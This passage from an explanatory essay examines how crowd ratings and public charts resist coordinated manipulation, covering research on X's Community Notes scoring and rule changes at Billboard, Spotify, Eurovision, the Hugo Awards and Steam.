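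An important limit of the simulation is that the researchers chose the rules for how people rate. Its artificial ratings also can't show how much X's solicited ratings would help. But even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm left at least 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in how generously they rated.

An obvious remedy is to give more weight to raters with a good record. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) tested this in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, using 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Their method removes the effects of each rater's generosity and viewpoint, then gives more influence to raters whose remaining judgements match the estimated quality of notes. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy.

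The researchers then simulated coordinated down-rating by groups of 10 to 80 real, established raters. The new weights reduced the average squared shift in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%. In the largest attack, the typical shift fell from about 0.57 standard deviations to 0.48, so most of it remained. These raters had earned their reputations honestly before the attack, as many fans would have, and a fan who rates unfairly only for one favourite singer keeps most of that reputation.

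### Raters who learn to agree

Bridging also depends on people being willing to disagree. In September 2022, X began scoring contributors partly on whether their ratings matched each note's final status, and new contributors needed a high enough score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes than other topics.

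The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people rate as they expect the majority to rate. If this is right, the system created some of the agreement it measured, without any coordinated campaign.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, give a more favourable account of an earlier change, X's switch from majority voting to bridging in February 2022. They compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less divided into two camps. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but followed the division between the camps less closely. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher average scores, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Bertani and colleagues think the new rule may have encouraged people to look beyond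 their usual loyalties when judging notes.

Both studies found that estimated viewpoints moved closer together. People may have become fairer or learned to hide their disagreement, and ratings alone can't show which. Hiding is the more plausible explanation for the later period, because people had an incentive to match the final result. However, both studies compare periods before and after a change on a growing platform, so other changes may have contributed.

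### Most notes never appear

The most visible drawback of bridging is that it leaves most notes undecided. In January 2025, 88.1% of notes still needed more ratings. According to Truong and colleagues, the proportion rated helpful peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025.

The share of notes that X publishes has since recovered somewhat. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, or just under 11%. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes about 6%. Notes also arrive late. In X's data up to January 2025, published notes appeared an average of 26 hours after they were needed, while half of a post's reposts typically come within about six hours.

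Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* points out that these programmes struggle with divisive topics because opponents have to agree that a post is misleading before anyone sees the note. But for many notes, too few ratings are a bigger problem than disagreement.

In the worked examples of the notes formula earlier, the penalty applied to every rating, so the size of a crowd made no difference. X's current version instead gives each note a fixed penalty. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness:

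$$i_n=\bar r\,\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

Here i_n is the note's score, k is its number of ratings, and r̄ is the average support left after the model accounts for the raters' generosity and viewpoints. X still requires a score of 0.40. If r̄ is 0.6, as it was when the evenly divided crowd unanimously approved a note, the note needs 18 ratings. If r̄ is 0.45, it needs 72.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only because of their score. About a third would pass if they received enough additional ratings like the ones they had. Many will never get those ratings, since 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

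### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026 Laprevotte proposed comparing each note with notes X has already published. The rule uses eight measures: the strength of support and of opposition on each side of the viewpoint scale, the number of raters on each side, and the number near each end. A new note qualifies only if its evidence is at least as strong on every measure as that of at least five published notes, and no rejected note had evidence at least as strong as its own. It also needs a minimum amount of support, and must still qualify if one strongly negative rating is added.

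Laprevotte replayed this rule on the 857,256 recent notes. It would have published 105,019 of them, including about three-quarters of those that X published and 35,945 that X did not. For notes published by both, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

Raters whom X had asked at random found the rule's additions about as helpful as the notes that only X had published. Of their "helpful" or "not helpful" ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the additions, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X had published. But X's published notes as a whole scored 90.8%, so the additions would slightly lower the average. A replay also can't show how people would have rated the additions after seeing them published.

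The proposal makes suppression harder but promotion easier. Laprevotte simulated adding ratings from coordinated, established accounts to 10,000 notes of each kind. The combined system publishes any note that either the core formula or the new rule accepts:

| Attack | Coordinated accounts | Success against core formula | Success against combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an unpublished note published | 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
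| Getting an unpublished note published | 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| Getting an unpublished note published | 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Removing a published note | 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Removing a published note | 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| Removing a published note | 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% |

A stricter version, which also requires a note to still qualify after losing one supporter, reduces the five-account promotion rate to 11.9% and the number of additional notes from 35,945 to 19,927.

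With 20 accounts, the choice of rule makes little difference. The accounts could belong to one operator or to 20 volunteers. The simulation gave them more influential records than most people have and left out some of X's safeguards, so success rates on the real system are probably lower. Even so, the results suggest that bridging protects notes with few ratings least, since a handful of people can make up a large share of the raters.

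### One scale for every disagreement

The single, mostly left-right scale in Community Notes works badly for a disagreement that has little to do with politics.

Suppose a music site borrowed the political scale. The 10,000 fans in the song campaign, half on each side, all rate the song as helpful. With the same generosity and viewpoints as before, and X's fixed penalty, the song scores about 0.60 and passes easily. If 10,000 people on the left instead support a song for an abortion-rights campaign, that song scores about 0.27 and fails, even if they came to it independently and the first song's fans coordinated everything in a group chat.

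The first result would reverse if the scale measured musical taste. The 10,000 fans would all sit at the same end, and their song would score 0.27 too. The fans' behaviour is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which disagreement the system measures. Learning the scale from music ratings might not solve this, because the system would use the split that best predicts all the ratings, and a small fandom would probably have little effect on that split.

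Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one scale is enough even for Community Notes. They fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second scale, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. On a more recent set of ratings, adding this scale reduced the error by 6% when predicting ratings that weren't used to fit the model, while a third scale added very little. In another test, a second scale learned from other topics helped predict how people would rate notes about Covid-19 and Ukraine. The trust interpretation is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from the topics.

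This second disagreement is strongly related to which notes X publishes. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note can therefore have support from both left and right and still fail because people who distrust institutions reject it.

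Adding the second scale would not by itself get these notes published, because their scores are low in both versions of the model. Some of the notes may be less helpful. The platform would also have to decide whether to require agreement on both scales, which is stricter than the current rule, or on either one, which is looser.

There are reasons to keep the model simple. Goyal and colleagues point out that a typical rater sees less than 1% of notes, so extra scales may fit noise, and that a single scale explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Selvam and colleagues worry that extra scales would reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style. For a music chart, though, differences in taste may be what the operator needs to measure.

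### Minorities and small communities

A strict requirement for agreement also favours subjects on which people already agree. In the data Andreou and Sirivianos used, X published 27.2% of the notes about scams, but 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. People who need corrections on contested subjects therefore get fewer of them, even though false claims about those subjects may matter more.

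Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) give an example from basketball in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. Suppose fans of the Boston Celtics and the New York Knicks agree only on posts about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams. A bridging system could fill the page with posts about Allen and leave out most of what either group came to discuss.

One proposed remedy is a minimum guarantee of representation. If a list has k places and n users, any group of at least n/k people who all like the same item must have at least one member who likes something on the list. On a chart with 100 places and 10 million listeners, a group would need 100,000 people to qualify, whether they were volunteers or paid, so a group of 10,000 fans would be guaranteed nothing.

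The guarantee is weak, because it is met for a whole group if just one member likes an already popular item. But it limits the harm to large minorities without requiring the operator to label anyone by race, religion or politics. In an experiment with comments about campus protests, it gave more users a comment they approved of without reducing other measures of the conversation's quality. A ranking by total votes could use the same guarantee, since it can also fill every place with the majority's favourites.

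Small language communities have a different problem, which is too few raters. Notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. Of the ten language groups they studied, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after this adjustment. Most of the Greek shortfall therefore came from a lack of raters, which changing the viewpoint scale wouldn't fix. X could recruit more people who read the language or ask existing raters more often.

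### What protection costs honest raters

An operator who wants a firm guarantee against manipulation cannot avoid losing some honest information. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises a theorem that puts a lower bound on that loss. The theorem covers recommenders in general, not only those that use bridging.

They call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can't cause more than c units of damage in total, where damage means making predictions less accurate. Any such system must, in the worst case, discard this much information from each genuine rater:

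$$\text{information discarded}=\Omega\!\left(\log\frac{n}{c}\right)$$

The symbol Ω means the loss grows at least in proportion to the logarithm. If c is 1, preparing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 doubles this lower bound, since log 10,000 is twice log 100.

A newcomer who knows a great deal about music looks much like one who guesses at random until both have rated many songs. A system that lets the expert influence recommendations immediately must let the guesser do so too. An attacker with thousands of guessers could do a lot of damage before the system learned to ignore them.

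Resnick and Sami also designed a method, the Influence Limiter, whose loss grows at the same logarithmic rate. Each rater starts with a tiny amount of influence, c/n. When someone rates an item, the system records how far that rating moved the prediction for another user. If that user later rates the item, the system can tell whether the change helped. Raters gain influence when they improve predictions and lose it when they make them worse. No identity can do more than c/n of net damage, so n identities can't do more than c. The method disadvantages honest newcomers, whose opinions count for little until they build a record.

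The theorem counts only the immediate damage a bad rating does to a prediction and ignores how the rating might mislead the system later. Its loss figure is a worst case, and the loss on an ordinary day might be much smaller. The guarantee also requires a limit on how many identities an attacker can create, such as a phone-number requirement. Without one, a system can resist the attacker only by discarding everything that genuine raters contribute, which would make it useless.

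The proof covers ratings controlled by one attacker, so it treats 10,000 paid people who follow instructions the same as 10,000 fake accounts. Checking that they are real makes the attack more expensive but doesn't remove the problem. Community Notes doesn't guarantee this kind of robustness, and no single user's later opinion settles whether a rating was useful, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how much honest information X discards.

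A later paper, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, is more encouraging for minorities. It describes a protocol for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. This is possible because each person can make different choices about whom to trust. A single public chart gives everyone the same order, so it can't satisfy every group in this way.

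## What happened when charts, contests and review sites changed their rules

A public chart combines everyone's choices into one ranking, so its operator needs a rule for organised crowds before knowing whether a particular crowd is honest. Billboard's music charts, the Eurovision Song Contest, the Hugo Awards for science fiction and the games shop Steam have all changed their rules after real people acted together. Each applied its new rule to everyone at once, without a controlled trial, so it is fairly easy to see how the rule changes a count but much harder to see how it changed people's behaviour.

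### Billboard and fans who buy in bulk

The American magazine Billboard ranks songs in its Hot 100 and albums in its Billboard 200. Its charts are meant to measure popularity but have never been a simple count of listeners. In MusicRadar's *There are so many ways a fan can support an artist*, a Billboard spokesperson says the company balances fans' activity by consumer access, revenue, data validation and industry guidance.

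Buying an album counts for much more than listening to it on the album chart, where one unit is either one purchase or 1,000 streams by paying subscribers. If 10,000 fans each play 30 tracks from an album on a paid service, they add 300 units, but they add 10,000 if each of them buys the album once. So fan organisers have good reason to concentrate on sales.

In 2020 Ariana Grande and Justin Bieber sold copies of their charity single "Stuck with U" through their own channels. They limited each buyer to four copies, which Complete Music Update pointed out was also the most Billboard would count from one person. The rapper 6ix9ine, whose own single had lost to theirs, accused them of manipulating the chart, and Bieber called the offer "strategy". Billboard still allowed such sales to count, but began counting them in the week the item shipped. Shipping could take months, so the rule removed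 most of the first-week advantage.

Billboard also stopped counting albums sold with a T-shirt or concert ticket at a single combined price, according to Official Charts' *Billboard announces new chart rules* (2020). Okayplayer reported that Billboard wanted the charts to reflect what consumers meant to buy, and that it admitted its earlier limits on bundles had fallen short. Three years later, Billboard partly reversed the rule by allowing up to two "fan packs" per album, each combining a physical copy with physical merchandise, according to Complete Music Update (2023). Its research had found that fans wanted to support artists this way. Billboard had therefore changed twice how it counted this kind of purchase, although nothing about the buyer had changed.

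In January 2022, Billboard adopted the rule most directly aimed at repeat buying. It began counting only one digital sale of a song or album per customer per week, but did not limit physical albums, according to International Business Times' *Billboard Introduces New Rules For Its Charts; BTS ARMY Reacts*. If 10,000 fans each buy four downloads of a song in one week, the limit reduces their contribution from 40,000 sales to 10,000, with each fan still counted once.

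Many BTS fans took the rule personally. A few months earlier, a member of the band had answered complaints about its number ones by suggesting that Billboard change the rules if it wanted streaming to matter more. According to We Got This Covered, he thought critics were picking on a boy band with unusually loyal fans.

Fans then adapted to the new rules. US BTS ARMY's *Purchasing Guide* strongly recommends buying only one copy. Even careful organisers had to guess whether the limit reset each week. The guide warns that it may not, because Billboard has sometimes appeared to count only one digital sale per customer, even across different weeks.

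We Got This Covered also reports that "Like Crazy", a 2023 single by the BTS member Jimin, had projected second-week sales of about 115,000, but only 14,800 registered. Because the first figure is a projection, the gap can't show how many purchases Billboard rejected or how many of those were repeats.

From 30 June 2023, Billboard stopped counting downloads from artists' own webstores towards the Hot 100. These stores often sold several versions of a song, and 92.9 NIN's *‘Billboard’ Hot 100 Chart No Longer Counting Digital Downloads From Artists’ Webstores* mentions acoustic and dance versions of Taylor Swift's "Anti-Hero" as well as singles by BTS. In *Billboard Will Stop Counting Artist's Website Sales Towards Hot 100*, HotNewHipHop expected K-pop acts to lose most, along with the rapper Nicki Minaj, whose fans had repeatedly bought her music in bulk.

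Billboard's rule against counting downloads from artists' own websites is harder to defend than the one-copy limit. Someone who buys a single download from a band's website has done the same thing as someone who buys one elsewhere, but only the purchase made elsewhere counts. Billboard had reduced mass buying by excluding all sales from the shops where much of it happened, including sales to ordinary customers.

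The company was more selective with albums. In March 2025 it limited each album to four digital versions sold only through the artist's shop, and required extra checks on physical shipments outside "established sales trends", according to Whiskey Riff's *Billboard just cracked down on bots chart manipulation* (2025). Hank FM's *Billboard Cracks Down on Bots & Chart Manipulation* adds that those digital albums had to cost at least $7.99 and that buyers had to redeem them before they counted. Shops had to supply location data, and any shop that reported illegitimate sales three times in a year faced suspension from reporting for at least 90 days.

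Michigan Public (2026) reported that BTS were still at the top of the album chart in April 2026. We would expect this even if the limits cut repeat purchases, because they don't reduce the size of a very large fan base. The result doesn't show how well the limits work, because Billboard has no parallel chart under the old rules, and BTS's popularity and release schedule changed over the same years.

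### What a free stream is worth

Billboard counted paid and free streams equally until 2018, when it began giving subscribers' streams more weight. It has since narrowed the difference twice. *Billboard just made ‘free’ streams worth more on its US charts* (Music Business Worldwide, 2025) gives the earlier album formulas, and *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts, YouTube Returns* (Houghton, 2026) gives the one due in January 2027. The last two columns apply these formulas to 10,000 fans who each play 30 tracks.

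| Formula | Paid streams per album unit | Free streams per album unit | Units if all the fans subscribe | Units if none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 240 | 80 |
| Charts dated from 17 January 2026 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 300 | 120 |
| Charts dated from 16 January 2027 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 200 |

The case for unequal weights is mainly about money. Jimmy Iovine, then at Apple, argued in 2017 that paying subscribers should have an advantage. In 2024 paid services brought American rights holders $11.685 billion, compared with $1.83 billion from free ones. If a chart is meant to measure commercial success, that difference is relevant.

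Billboard's January 2026 formula gave free streams more weight than before, but YouTube wanted all plays to count equally and withdrew its data. Its head of music, Lyor Cohen, argued that Billboard was ignoring fans who didn't subscribe. This is a fair complaint about a chart meant to measure what people hear, but counting every play equally would still favour people who play a song repeatedly.

YouTube's data will return to the Billboard charts with the tracking week of 1–7 January 2027. The Source's *YouTube Views Set to Rejoin Billboard Charts in 2027* (2026) predicts that hip-hop and Latin artists will gain, because their audiences use YouTube heavily. Artists whose listeners mostly pay for streaming will lose ground to them, though their own streams will count as much as before.

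Comparing the first charts under the new formula with the 2026 charts won't isolate the effect of the new weight because, as Houghton notes, the 2026 charts lacked YouTube altogether. The comparison will mix the return of YouTube's data with the new weight for every other free stream. Billboard could separate the two by also calculating the January charts with the old weight. That would show the formula's immediate effect on positions, but not how fans and labels adapt to it later.

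### Streams that Spotify took away

On 29 June 2026, Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" reached number one on Spotify's daily American chart after its streams rose by about 70% in a day. Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams that it didn't believe came from genuine listeners, and the song fell to fourth place. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026) stresses that nobody has suggested Todd or his team was involved.

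The motive was probably to profit from bets on Kalshi, an American prediction market, where people had been trading on which song would lead Spotify's American chart in June. That market had attracted about $3 million. If a trader bought 50,000 contracts at 5 cents each, and each paid $1 if a song reached number one, the trader would spend $2,500 and could receive $50,000. The trader could then spend up to $47,500 on fake plays without losing money. This would work even if nobody liked the song or heard about it again after the market paid out.

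Caleb Davies, who trades on music charts, spotted the jump and calculated that it had about a 1 in 77 octillion chance of happening at random, according to *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026). A bell curve gives that probability for a change 11.24 standard deviations above the average. But a bell curve fitted to ordinary days doesn't allow for viral clips or fan campaigns, which can also make a song jump. His calculation shows that the day was extraordinary, but it can't identify the cause.

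Other evidence made it unlikely that fans caused the jump. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* found no fandom, online activity or promotion to match it, and almost all the extra streams came from the United States. The same jump would have been much harder to assess for an artist with BTS's following, because half a million extra plays in a day would be believable.

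There is still no conclusive evidence that Kalshi traders bought the streams, and Spotify hasn't confirmed a link. To delete the streams, Spotify only had to judge that no genuine listener was behind them. Billboard couldn't reject bulk purchases on the same grounds, because real people had paid for the music.

Spotify corrected its chart only after Kalshi, a betting market, had paid out on the uncorrected version. A source at Spotify said the company would add checks before publishing its charts. That should help with this kind of fraud, because delaying a daily chart by a few hours is easier than recovering money a market has already paid out. Deleting streams also makes it harder for outsiders to check a decision, though in this case they could still see the original total because Kworb, which tracks Spotify's figures, doesn't apply later corrections.

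Regulators are still working out how common streaming fraud is. In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud* inquiry asked for evidence about bot farms, click farms, hijacked accounts and other methods, with replies due by 21 December. The inquiry is mainly about royalties that fraudsters divert from other musicians. Click farms can employ people as well as machines, so a rule against bots alone would miss some of the methods the inquiry covers.

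### Eurovision's twenty votes

In the Eurovision final, each country's viewers and professional jury separately award points to ten songs, giving 12 to their favourite. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which runs the contest, let viewers vote up to 20 times, but not for their own country.

At the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest, Israel's Yuval Raphael won the public vote with 297 points but received only 60 from the juries. She finished second with 357, behind Austria's JJ on 436. Eurovision News Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking network, reported that the Israeli Government Advertising Agency had paid for online advertisements encouraging people to vote for her. Videos in several languages asked viewers to use all 20 votes.

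The rules allowed this promotion, and the people who responded to it may have been sincere. Some may have loved the song, and others may have wanted to support Israel during the war in Gaza. Several broadcasters asked the EBU to review the voting because they were concerned that a government could buy more publicity than a singer or broadcaster could, and that giving each voter 20 votes favored the most determined supporters.

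Voting repeatedly is especially useful under this scoring system. Suppose 10,000 viewers in one country each vote once for the leading song, while 600 organised supporters of another song each vote 20 times. The supporters cast 12,000 votes, and their song gets the 12 points. With a limit of ten votes each, they would cast only 6,000 and would need more than 1,000 people to win. But if everyone already used every vote, halving the limit would not change the ranking.

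In November 2025 the EBU reduced the limit to ten votes per payment method for the 2026 contest. It also discouraged disproportionate promotion by third parties, especially governments, and restored juries to the semi-finals. Each jury grew from five members to seven, with at least two aged 18 to 25.

Juries respond less to advertising, but they can coordinate too. In 2022 the EBU found irregular voting patterns among six national juries in a semi-final and replaced their scores. It dropped juries from the semi-finals the following year. Bringing juries back reduces the influence of an organised audience but gives more power to a small group, where a private agreement requires far fewer people.

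The new limit halves the number of votes that devoted fans of any entry can cast, whether or not a government encouraged them. Songs that are popular with the public but not with juries will find it harder to reach the final. The promotion rule depends on the word "disproportionate", so the EBU has to judge how much publicity is too much.

Comparing Israel's public scores in 2025 and 2026 can't isolate the effect of the vote limit, because the EBU changed the limit, the juries and the promotion rule at the same time. Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Iceland also withdrew over Israel's participation, which removed their viewers' points. The songs change every year too. The EBU could learn more by recounting the 2025 ballots with at most ten votes per person, although this would assume that people would have spread their votes the same way under that limit.

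### Dividing a ballot at the Hugo Awards

The Hugo Awards are meant to honour the best science fiction and fantasy of the previous year. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the finalists and then vote on them. In 2015 each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists.

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention nominate works for the Hugo Awards. Most members nominated different works, so a fairly small group could take every place in a category by agreeing on a list. Two related campaigns, the Sad Puppies and Rabid Puppies, did this in 2015. They published their lists openly and argued that the awards had come to favour a literary and political clique. The campaigns didn't need false identities, because anyone could join the convention for $40 and vote.

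The campaigns' lists took all the places in several categories. Other members responded in the final vote by ranking "No Award" first, and five categories ended without a winner. Authors on the lists lost, including some who hadn't asked for the campaigns' support, and so did the authors whom the lists had pushed out.

The convention's members then adopted a new counting rule, E Pluribus Hugo, which took effect in 2017. Every ballot has one point in each category and divides it equally among the nominated works that are still in the running. If S is the set of surviving works and b is one ballot's list, then work j's score is

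$$s_j=\sum_{b\ni j}\frac{1}{|b\cap S|}$$

In each round, the administrators compare the two works with the lowest scores and eliminate the one that appears on fewer ballots. They then divide the points from each ballot that listed it among the other works still on that ballot. They repeat this until the required number of finalists remains.

Imagine a category with three places. Sixty members of a slate nominate A, B and C. Six other people nominate only A, three nominate only B, 50 nominate only D and 45 nominate only E. Under the old rule, A, B and C would take every place with 66, 63 and 60 nominations. The new rule works like this:

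| Work | Ballots listing it | Score in round 1 | Score after C goes out | Score after B goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 26 | 36 | 66 |
| B | 63 | 23 | 33 | Out |
| C | 60 | 20 | Out | Out |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

B and C have the lowest scores in the first round, and C is eliminated because it is on fewer ballots. A and B then have the lowest scores, and B is eliminated. The finalists are A, D and E, so the slate gets one place instead of three. Its members still have plenty of influence, but they can't use the same full vote to fill every place.

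The protection is weaker when other voters' choices are more scattered, and real categories often have dozens of works with a few supporters each. If only 18 people nominate E, it is compared with C in the first round and eliminated, because C is on 60 ballots. C is eliminated next, and the slate keeps two of the three places.

Jameson Quinn and Bruce Schneier, who helped to develop the rule, tested it on the actual 2015 ballots in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (2016). They found that the slates would have lost a place or two in some categories and that nothing would have changed in others. The rule limits how many places a bloc can take, but a bloc that is large enough relative to everyone else will still win most of them.

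If 60 fans of a television series independently nominate the same three episodes, E Pluribus Hugo reduces the weight of their nominations as much as if they had been following instructions. The rule resembles Buterin's discount for donors who support the same projects, except that it uses only nominations in the current category and needs no record of past behaviour.

Slates had much less success in 2017, but the new rule wasn't the only change. The convention had also increased the number of finalists from five to six, slate organisers had promoted shorter lists, and interest in the campaigns may have been fading anyway. Quinn and Schneier's replay avoids these complications by counting the same ballots in two ways, but it can't show how organisers would have changed their lists to suit the new rule.

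### Steam and Helldivers 2

Steam, Valve's PC games shop, shows the percentage of reviewers who recommend each game. The score is meant to help customers decide whether to buy. People can review a game only if it is in their Steam library, and the main score counts only reviewers who bought it through Steam. These rules exclude people who have never owned the game, but not customers who protest together.

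Valve at first left such protests in the score and gave shoppers a graph of reviews over time. In March 2019, it began using software to detect unusual bursts of reviews, which staff then investigate. If they decide that a burst is about something unrelated to whether future buyers will enjoy the game, they mark the period as "off-topic". The reviews stay on the site, but the score excludes every review from that period unless a shopper chooses to include them.

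Suppose a game has 100,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, and receives 30,000 negative reviews in a weekend. Its score falls to 69%. If Valve marks the weekend as off-topic, the score returns to 90%. Ordinary reviews from that weekend also stop counting, because the rule excludes every review from the period without trying to separate sincere reviewers from protesters.

Deciding what future buyers care about is the difficult part. In 2019, Valve decided that complaints about copy-protection software were off-topic because most players seemed not to mind it, though customers who do mind might reasonably disagree.

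In May 2024 Sony, the publisher of Helldivers 2, announced that people playing the game on Steam would have to link a PlayStation Network account. The network wasn't available in many of the countries where Steam had sold the game. Players organised a protest and left more than 200,000 negative reviews within days, and Steam stopped selling the game in more than 170 countries and territories. Sony then dropped the requirement, saying it had heard players' feedback.

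The protest was coordinated, and many of the reviewers had enjoyed the game until then. But customers in countries without the network urgently needed to know that the game might soon stop working there, and they could learn this from the burst of reviews but not from the older, higher score. Someone who looked only for a sudden change in opinion might have called the protest manipulation.

Sony reversed its decision after the reviews, but players were also demanding refunds, the press was covering the dispute, and the developer, Arrowhead, had an interest in keeping its audience. How much the reviews contributed is unknown, because there is no similar game whose players complained everywhere except in reviews. Players in many of the affected countries didn't benefit right away, because the sales restrictions stayed in place after Sony dropped the requirement.

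### The same rules in the song campaign

These operators mostly avoided judging who was sincere. They limited how much one person could add, required evidence that someone had paid, reduced the weight of identical ballots, or set aside a disputed period while keeping the votes visible. Each method would treat versions A and B of the song campaign alike, but the methods would differ greatly in how they affected the 10,000 participants.

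| Rule | Effect on 10,000 people boosting one song | Honest people who lose |
|---|---|---|
| Count one purchase each | If each buys four copies, 40,000 sales become 10,000 | Fans who want several copies |
| Require a purchase | Only those who buy still count | Listeners who can't or won't pay |
| Divide a ballot among its nominees | No effect if everyone nominates only this song | People who share several favourites |
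| Mark the hour as disputed | All 10,000 leave the main score but remain visible | Everyone else who voted in that hour |

A per-person limit requires a reliable way to identify people. Billboard's shops can use customer details and Eurovision can use payment methods, but someone with several bank cards can still get around a per-card limit. For the fan with 17 Twitter accounts, getting another bank card would be harder than opening another account, but not impossible.

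Requiring proof of purchase also deters some sponsors much more than others. At Billboard's minimum price of $7.99 for a digital album sold only through the artist's shop, 10,000 copies cost $79,900. A trader betting on the chart would get almost none of that back from the sales. A record label that secretly reimbursed the buyers would get much of it back as revenue, so the same copies would cost it far less.
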